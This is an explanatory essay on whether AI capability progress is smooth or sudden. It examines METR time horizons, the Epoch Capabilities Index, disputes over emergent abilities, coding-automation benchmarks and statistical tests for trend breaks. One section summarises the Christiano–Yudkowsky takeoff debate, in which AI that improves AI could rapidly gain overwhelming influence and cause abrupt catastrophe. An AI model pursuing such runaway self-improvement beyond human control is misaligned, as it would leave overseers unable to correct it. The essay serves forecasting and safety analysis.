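# Is AI Progress Smooth or Sudden? Reading the Evidence from Capability Trends and Coding Automation

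## What smooth and sudden progress mean

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Each generation has done better than the last on tests of mathematics, science and programming, but researchers who follow the results disagree about whether this progress is smooth or sudden. Some think capability rises steadily enough that past trends can help predict it a year or two ahead. Others think the important advances come suddenly, with little sign of them in earlier results. The answer affects how much warning governments, companies and AI developers can expect before AI gains a consequential new ability.

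The best-known indices of AI capability have risen fairly steadily, yet many software engineers say that coding agents changed their work within weeks, which would suggest a sudden jump in what the models can do. (A coding agent is an AI model that, given a goal, reads files, writes code, runs it and revises it over many steps.) This apparent conflict is partly verbal, because people use "sudden" to mean several different things.

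### Jumps, breaks and threshold effects

A jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend. The atomic bomb is one of the clearest cases in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, according to the survey's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

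A break is a lasting change in the slope of a trend, and an upward break is an acceleration. A trend can break without much of a jump, as land speed records did. The record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 miles per hour each year after that, yet no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. The question of whether AI progress sped up after September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared (a model trained to produce a long chain of working before it answers), is about a break.

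A threshold effect is a sudden change in how people use a tool, caused by steady improvement that eventually makes the tool worth using. Transatlantic flight is the best example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer could manage about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liner reached six years later, but it could not fly nearly as far as the 1,600 miles needed. Planes gained speed and range year after year while ships remained the only way across. Then in 1919 Alcock and Brown flew across non-stop in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Their flight equalled about 350 years of earlier progress in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It was not a similar leap in aircraft speed, and AI Impacts found no jump in airspeed records equal to ten or more years of earlier progress until 1956.

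The same event can be a jump on one measure and not show up on another, even when both are accurate. An engineer who finds that she can now hand a whole task to a coding agent experiences a jump, as the Atlantic passenger did, while a capability index, like the airspeed record, may not show one.

Jumps and breaks also tend to happen together, which makes them hard to tell apart at the time. Grace found 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new superconductor raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

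### What the history of technology suggests

AI Impacts calls a jump in progress a discontinuity and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it.

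With these definitions, the group examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of them. Most were in irregular data. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the intercontinental missile and the Pyramid of Djoser. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but the group had looked for trends likely to have them, so that share is roughly an upper bound for technology in general.

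The size of a jump also depends on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If one assumes that ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was a jump of around 400 years of progress. But warship sizes had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and measured against that curve the jump was 11 or 13 years.

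Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a discontinuity. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and is often remembered as a revolution, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. These results offer limited reassurance because the survey used a ten-year threshold. That threshold suits bridges and pyramids, but the leading AI models change several times a year, so an advance of even two years would be a shock, and the survey would have missed it.

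AI Impacts wrote *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* before finishing the survey. The paper starts from the rarity of large jumps and asks what special reason there is to expect one from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple insight, but people have found many simple things and jumps have stayed rare. Another is that the first such system may spread across millions of computers at once, but so does any new software, and it normally replaces something only slightly worse. The paper finds none of the arguments convincing and calls the question open. Grace later wrote that discontinuities had turned out to be more common than she had thought, "though still not that common", which weakens the starting assumption without overturning it.

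One of their replies bears on the engineers' testimony. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres per second, makers would spend up to about a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay accordingly. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would hardly change. They therefore expect the things people care about to change more smoothly than technical scores do, and they cite nuclear weapons, which were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Reports about coding agents describe the opposite pattern, in which scores improved smoothly but usefulness changed suddenly. The gun argument holds only if makers can see the threshold coming and buyers pay the full price of crossing it. If a developer improves a general-purpose model and sells it at much the same price as before, users can get the gain all at once.

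### The dispute over takeoff

The older argument about smooth and sudden progress is about a larger event that writers on AI risk call "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs in his book *Superintelligence* as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days.

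Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Bostrom would call such a takeoff moderate.) Christiano argues that a cruder version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a cruder AGI would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds the powerful version. By the same reasoning, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it, so the feedback would begin gently.

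Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, answered Christiano point by point in a published written exchange in 2021. He agrees that every invention has precursors, but argues that a system with 95% of the final technology may have less than 10% of the final impact. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing methods but still broke the trend in playing strength. He expects regulation and slow adoption to limit the effects of weak AI, so that world output grows at perhaps 5% a year until an abrupt catastrophe.

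His reply on self-improvement is the strongest part of the exchange, and a nuclear reactor illustrates it. Each neutron in a reactor causes some average number of further neutrons. If that number is 0.999, a chain that starts from one neutron produces about 1,000 in total and dies out. If it is 1.001, only 0.002 higher, the expected number in each generation keeps growing and reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. If AI research speeds up further AI research in this way, the period in which AI is a mediocre researcher might last only a month. Christiano's argument depends on that period lasting years, and the existence of weaker precursors does not show that it will.

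Much of the rest of the debate is about how humans compare with chimpanzees. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build power stations. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a small change in design can unlock abilities across a huge range of subjects. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting for scientific or industrial success, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems more useful at every stage, and progress tends to be smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. Neither could point to a case similar enough to AI to settle the question. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

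Both men can accept that capabilities have improved smoothly so far. Their forecasts differ over the extent to which weaker systems will change the economy before stronger ones arrive, and over what happens once AI can do AI research. Steady growth in a capability index is therefore weak evidence for one forecast over the other, at least until automated research begins to matter.

Smooth progress can also be fast. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes in its textbook between continuity, which is whether progress follows a predictable path, and speed, which is how long the path takes. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Tom Davidson's model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that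 could automate all of them. He predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of smooth progress that could look sudden. Human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year. As AI output goes from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300, total output grows by 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. If human output also grows a little, the economy doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, which passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Someone who watched only total output would notice very little until the third year.

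### How the time horizon works

Most of the argument about recent progress relies on two measures. One is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon is measured in human working time, a model with a two-hour horizon may take minutes or all night to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

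METR's staff first time people with relevant expertise on each task. They then run each model on the tasks, around eight times per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and record how often it succeeds. Success falls as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, describes the fall:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success drops. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length counts as an equal step. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon for any other success rate is the task length at which the same curve crosses that rate.

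METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For an invented model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the curve then gives these values:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
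| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For this model it is 24 minutes, which is the more useful figure for someone who needs reliable work.

The time horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that results on very easy tasks make the curve too flat. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The invented model's two hours could become 78 minutes, and its 24 minutes could become 48. The suite also has only about 230 tasks, which take from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about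 two in each direction, and adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A jump must be much larger than that to show up in time horizons.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, wear out. Early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the top, so no single benchmark covers many years. The research institute Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

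score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because only differences count in the formula, the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, and the researchers fixed both by reference to one benchmark. The published index rescales the numbers so that they are easier to read.

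In an invented example, two benchmarks both have slope 2, but the easier has difficulty 1 and the harder has difficulty 2. A model of ability 1.5 scores 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder. Its successor, of ability 2.5, scores 95% and 73%. The same one-unit gain in ability raises the score by 22 points on one test and 46 on the other. The index removes bends in the trend that come from a test's difficulty in this way. Epoch uses models that took both tests to estimate the gap in difficulty, so it can compare an old model that took only the easier test with a new one that took only the harder.

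Because the fit uses no dates, a straight-line trend in the abilities of successive frontier models would not be an artifact of the method. The index also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its ability (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their original scale, each additional unit of ability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

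Ho and colleagues say that a single index number cannot capture everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, than its overall ability implied, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. A developer that concentrates on programming could make a sudden advance in it that would only slightly raise an average over dozens of benchmarks.

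### Why coding draws the most attention

Programming is unusually easy to grade because a computer can run the code and check whether it passes a set of tests, thousands of times and without a human judge. This helps evaluators, and it lets developers reward a model in training for solutions that work. Programmers also leave records of their work, normally as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base that colleagues review before merging (accepting) them. Researchers can count and date pull requests and see which ones reviewers turned down. Few other professions use AI so heavily every day and document the results so thoroughly.

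Coding is convenient to study, but it may be a poor guide to other kinds of tasks. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Coding also matters to the takeoff dispute because much of AI research is writing and running software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by people, identifies how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. It suggests that planners who assume a long wait for AGI should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks unaided, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. These thresholds are judgements about where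 to look and aren't based on a measured tipping point. But they direct attention to AI's effect on AI research, where Christiano and Yudkowsky expect different things to happen.

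## Choose a measure, and see what it does to the picture

All-or-nothing scoring is a common reason why one accurate chart shows sudden progress and another doesn't. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed at the whole task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 97% reliability per step, it will succeed 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82%.

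| Reliability per step | Average steps right out of 20 | 5-step tasks finished | 20-step tasks finished | 100-step tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.0 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 19.0 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 19.4 | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If a model's reliability on each step of a 20-step task rises from 95% to 99%, the average number of correct steps rises from 19 to 19.8, but the rate of completing the whole task, which is what matters to a user who needs all of it done, more than doubles.

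Steady progress on the steps can also look like a surge over time. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year, the success rate on the 20-step task rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and 88%. The largest gains come in the second and third years, even though the error rate falls by the same proportion every year. Small tests can make the surge look more sudden. Someone who tried the first of these models on 50 tasks would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes, and might well conclude that it lacked the ability.

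A mistake often matters less in a real task than it does here, because a coding agent can run its program, notice the mistake and fix it. But researchers have argued about similar arithmetic since 2022.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which language models seemed to acquire a skill abruptly as they got larger. The paper called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Its charts plotted scores against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), not dates. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

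Another of their cases shows how such a pattern can mislead experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's later model PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, clearly beat chance. If abilities often appear like this, tests on today's models give little warning of what larger ones will do.

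Wei and colleagues raised the scoring objection themselves. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring of long answers could hide small gains that compound, but thought this was at best part of the explanation, because they saw the same pattern on multiple-choice tests. On six tasks where the smaller models' accuracy had stayed near chance, they found that the probability those models gave to the right answers rose steadily with size, but they could not tell from this at what size accuracy would rise sharply.

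A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring objection was the main explanation. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer needs *L* tokens, it gets the whole answer right with probability roughly *p* to the power *L*. The researchers tested this on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication with GPT-3 models of several sizes. Under all-or-nothing marking, the longer answers showed the familiar sharp rise. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used all-or-nothing marking on many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

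Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold. A model can raise the probability it gives the right option from 10% to 30% without improving its score, because it still gives a wrong option a higher probability. A slightly better model that ranks the right option first gets full marks. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the sudden gains of Google's LaMDA models disappeared. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, multiple-choice grading and exact matching. The group also created "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

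Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the reply had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and later experiments support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two broad multiple-choice exams at successive points in their training, and plotted the results against the models' error in predicting the next token. Until that error fell below a certain level, the models did no better than guessing, whether measured by accuracy, the probability they gave the correct choice, or Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored small models on addition by the worst token in each answer, a measure with no threshold. The models still fell into two groups instead of spreading out evenly between good and bad.

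The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden progress but not all. It cites sharp transitions in continuous scores, in performance on single examples and in the internal workings of models during training.

So some skills do seem to arrive suddenly, but the best evidence for this comes from single skills, often in experiments where researchers can watch one model learn. Charts of frontier progress mostly compare finished models on tests that a model either passes or fails, so a sharp rise on them is weak evidence that anything sudden happened inside the models. This is only partly reassuring, because predicting a surge with the formula requires measuring the error per step and knowing roughly how many steps the task needs. And if a dangerous task requires every step to succeed, the all-or-nothing score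 is the one that matters.

### How steeply success falls with task length

The same reasoning applies to the time horizon, because longer tasks usually have more steps. If the success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, most tasks are either nearly hopeless or nearly solved, and an improvement in the models moves tasks across a whole range of lengths from the first group to the second. If the success rate falls gently, an improvement slightly raises the odds of success on tasks of every length. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) named these two patterns in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* and tried to find out which one describes ordinary office work.

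The MIT FutureTech group started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. It kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and used GPT-5 to turn each one into short, realistic assignments that included all the necessary information. For each assignment, five of 41 models each wrote a response. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the responses from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager could use the response without edits. The July 2026 version of the study covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings.

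In mid-2024, frontier models produced usable work on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they did so on more than 70%. The models did only slightly worse on longer tasks. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%.

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the same slope on METR's data and got a fall of 1.08, four times as steep. METR fitted each model separately and got an average of 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. Part of that difference may come from pooling strong and weak models, which tends to flatten a curve.

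In the table below, an invented model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its successor can do tasks ten times as long at every success rate. The flat curve has the slope that Mertens and colleagues found, and the steep one has a slope of 2.0.

| Human time for the task | Success on the flat curve, before and after | Success on the steep curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 57%, 63% | 88%, 98% |
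| 1 hour | 50%, 57% | 50%, 88% |
| 10 hours | 43%, 50% | 12%, 50% |
| 100 hours | 37%, 43% | 2%, 12% |

Both successors have time horizons ten times longer than their predecessors'. With the flat curve, nobody's work changes much, but with the steep one, people who do ten-hour tasks go from an assistant that nearly always fails to one that succeeds half the time.

A doubling time can be a poor guide to speed when the curve of success rate against task length is flat. In the MIT data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is at the fast end of published estimates. But with a slope of 0.27, each doubling adds only about two percentage points to the success rate on a given task. If the curve were almost level, a tiny rise in the success rate would produce an even shorter doubling time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report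 the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

Subject matter alone doesn't seem to explain why METR's slope is so much steeper, since computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT sample have a slope of 0.29, close to the overall figure. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changes its slope either. Errors in workers' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of about 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason is the kind of task. METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, and in software one wrong step can make everything after it fail, whereas a memo with a weak paragraph may still be good enough to send.

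Both samples leave out a good deal of real work. METR's tasks are fairly tidy and mostly in software. The MIT assignments are done without files, software or colleagues, and they limit the models' answers to 700 words. If a three-day job comes with all its background supplied and its result fits on two pages, it has probably lost much of what made it long. The researchers point out that a word limit should hurt performance most on the longest tasks and so make the curve steeper, but this doesn't address the missing files and colleagues. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), the announcement of an earlier version, itself mentions that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

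An average over thousands of tasks can also rise smoothly while performance on single tasks changes abruptly. If each task went from failure to success in one month, and those months were spread evenly over five years, the average would climb steadily. The flat curve shows that task length is a poor predictor of which tasks models can do, but workers could still be taken by surprise. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the study has no evidence about what happened to coding agents after that.

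### Two measures from the same runs

Two measures of the same experiments give different pictures in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026. *TasteVal* is designed to test how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, apart from their ability to write the code. The model under test proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports back. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip or 120 hours have passed. There are eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

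The compute multiplier measures how much computing time a model saves. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a given score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model did worse than the expert, the calculation instead uses the time the expert took to reach the model's final score. The performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of time, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

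The compute multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the break falls at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, around when many engineers say their own work changed. The performance multiplier from the same runs doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break.

The two can part because the last improvements to a solution are usually the most expensive. Imagine an expert who scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so that each further tenth of a point takes twice as much computing time. Four invented models then compare with the expert as follows:

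| Final score after 40 hours | Comparison with the expert | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | expert needed 10 hours for 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | expert needed 20 hours for 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | expert needed 40 hours for 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | model needed 20 hours for 1.0 | 2 |

From the first model to the last, the final score rises by 38% and the compute multiplier rises eightfold. The multiplier can also accelerate while the final score grows at a constant rate. Suppose the score doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 in one period and from 0.5 to 1.0 in the next. If the same relationship between compute and score held at lower scores, the multiplier would double two and a half times in the first period and five times in the second.

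This arithmetic may not be the whole explanation. It predicts a gradual bend, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a break at one date. The two would be hard to tell apart, though, with 17 frontier models spread over more than three years. Newer models may also have become quicker at finding a good approach, which the final score would not show. And the final scores could have a break that the test did not detect, since the p-value was 0.12 and the range for the doubling time runs from 8 to 30 months.

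Neither trend is precise. The range for the compute multiplier's recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, and results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The tasks are also unusually easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from two models on four of the tasks, as it would be hidden in much real research, the compute multipliers fell by about half. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance. Both models lost a similar share, so the result bears more on the size of the multipliers than on how fast they grow.

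The choice between the two measures has a large effect on forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent compute trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model that takes research skill as an input, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. The compute multiplier is the right kind of input for that model, which estimates how much research a fixed stock of chips can support. The final score is the right measure for predicting how good an AI model's solution will be after a week of work, and it gives no reason to bring a forecast forward.

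### Capability has no natural unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of these scales is the correct one. On the Celsius scale, going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 21. We don't know whether equal steps on a scale of AI capability are equal gains. A student who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be silly to call her 50% better. Test scores give a fairly reliable ranking, but Lewis thinks they give little more.

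Lewis's main example is the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes are the right unit of capability, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. If doublings are the right unit, it was an advance of 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight to get from one minute to 293. Lewis also finds that a model's horizon doubles, approximately, with every additional 6% of METR's tasks it completes. The same results therefore form a roughly straight line on a chart of tasks completed and an exponential curve on a chart of minutes.

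He suspects that the exponential comes partly from how the time people need grows with difficulty. A somewhat harder problem may take a person ten times as long, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in human time. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a forum post, goes further and doubts that the difficulty of digging a canal, factoring large numbers and persuading a head of state can be measured on a single scale of time.

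The ECI has a similar problem. Its units depend on the assumption that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, Lewis argues, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. He suggests that changes in the tests could explain the apparent acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons in 2024, because the harder tests may separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than the older tests did. He admits that his evidence for this is far from conclusive.

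This argument is right about straight lines and percentages, but some features of a chart remain when its scale changes. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, or the reverse, but it can't close a real gap between two neighbouring points or remove a sharp corner. So whether capability appears to grow exponentially depends mostly on the scale, while a break in the trend in a particular month can reflect a change in the models. However, new models arrive weeks or months apart and their scores are noisy, so a corner and a gentle bend can fit the same points.

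Lewis advises asking about specific consequences where possible, and he thinks money is the least bad general measure. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows roughly what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

### What to ask of a chart

Suppose a developer publishes a chart showing that its new model completes 82% of a set of coding tasks, up from 36% for its previous model. As in the 20-step example, this gain could come from the reliability of each step rising from 95% to 99%. To interpret the chart, a reader needs to know whether the scoring gave partial credit, roughly how many steps the tasks took, and how the two models compared on shorter tasks. If earlier models scored zero, it also matters whether the test had 20 tasks or 2,000, because a small test can miss a low success rate.

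*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions. It also helps to see results broken down by group and by task. A test that mixes easy and hard groups can show a threshold in its total that neither group shows alone, and an average over many tasks can hide sudden changes in a few of them.

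A reader can next check the vertical axis. If it shows a time horizon, it helps to see the success rate on tasks of a fixed length too, because a short doubling time means little when success rates barely change with task length. A claim that progress is speeding up can be tested by redrawing the chart on a logarithmic scale, or on a linear one if it is already logarithmic, to see whether the claim still holds. It also helps to know what else the testers recorded in the same runs, such as the time or money each model needed to reach a given result.

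The right measure depends on the decision it will inform. A manager who wants to hand over whole tasks needs the all-or-nothing score at the reliability her work requires, even if that score rises in sudden jumps. A regulator who wants early warning should ask for the error rate per step, which may have been falling for years before the first complete success.

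## Fit the trend and test it for a break

Once satisfied with the measure, a reader can fit a line to the results and check whether a single line describes them adequately. The choices an analyst makes before fitting the line can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one.

### Choose the models and the starting date

Most published trends include only models that beat every earlier release. This works for tracking the best available AI, but it makes the trend sensitive to luck. If chance inflates one model's score enough to set a record, later models that are slightly better but score lower are left out until one beats the inflated score. The chart then shows a false jump followed by a false plateau.

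The alternative is to include every main numbered release from a few companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes such a series, limited to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This approach keeps disappointing models but leaves out records set by other companies. A series limited to those three would omit xAI's Grok 4, which held METR's time-horizon record until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), by the forum user tdo.

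Developers also release models more often than they used to, which can look like faster progress. Suppose the best models inside the laboratories improve by exactly 10 points a year. If developers release one model a year, the public record is on average six months old and 5 points behind the best internal model. If they switch to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one month, or 0.8 points. From the last year of the old schedule to the first year of the new one, the average public record rises by about 14 points instead of 10, and an analyst might report a 40% acceleration. Epoch corrects for this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day.

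The starting date can matter even more. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that this shortened to four months in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The table gives the doubling time from each earlier model to Opus 4.6, using the central estimate and both ends of that interval.

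| Starting model | Doubling time if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours | If it is at 5 hours | If it is at 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.7 months | 5.6 months | 3.5 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 2.1 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.0 months | 8.1 months | 1.3 months |

The central estimates suggest that progress keeps getting faster, but the range in the bottom row runs from slower than the pace since 2019 to five times as fast. A recent starting date makes a recent change easier to see, but the estimate then depends on a few noisy points. A fit through all the models in between would be steadier than these two-point calculations, though it would have the same weakness.

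### Test each curve on models it has not seen

A flexible enough curve will pass close to almost any set of past points, so a good fit to past data proves little. In April 2026 Epoch ran a harder test, measuring how well each of eight curves predicted the performance of models released after the ones used to fit it.

Epoch ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematical ability, and a similar index for WeirdML. The mathematics index was built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, in much the same way as the ECI. WeirdML is a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

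For the ECI, Epoch first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and recorded how far each one missed the results of the next six months. It then added the next observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. Epoch chose the six-month window beforehand because it was long enough to test a real forecast but short enough for the limited history available.

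| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and their own pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace changes once, if the data justify the extra complexity |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
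| Power law | The pace rises in proportion to some power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by a growing amount every year |
| Hyperbola | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

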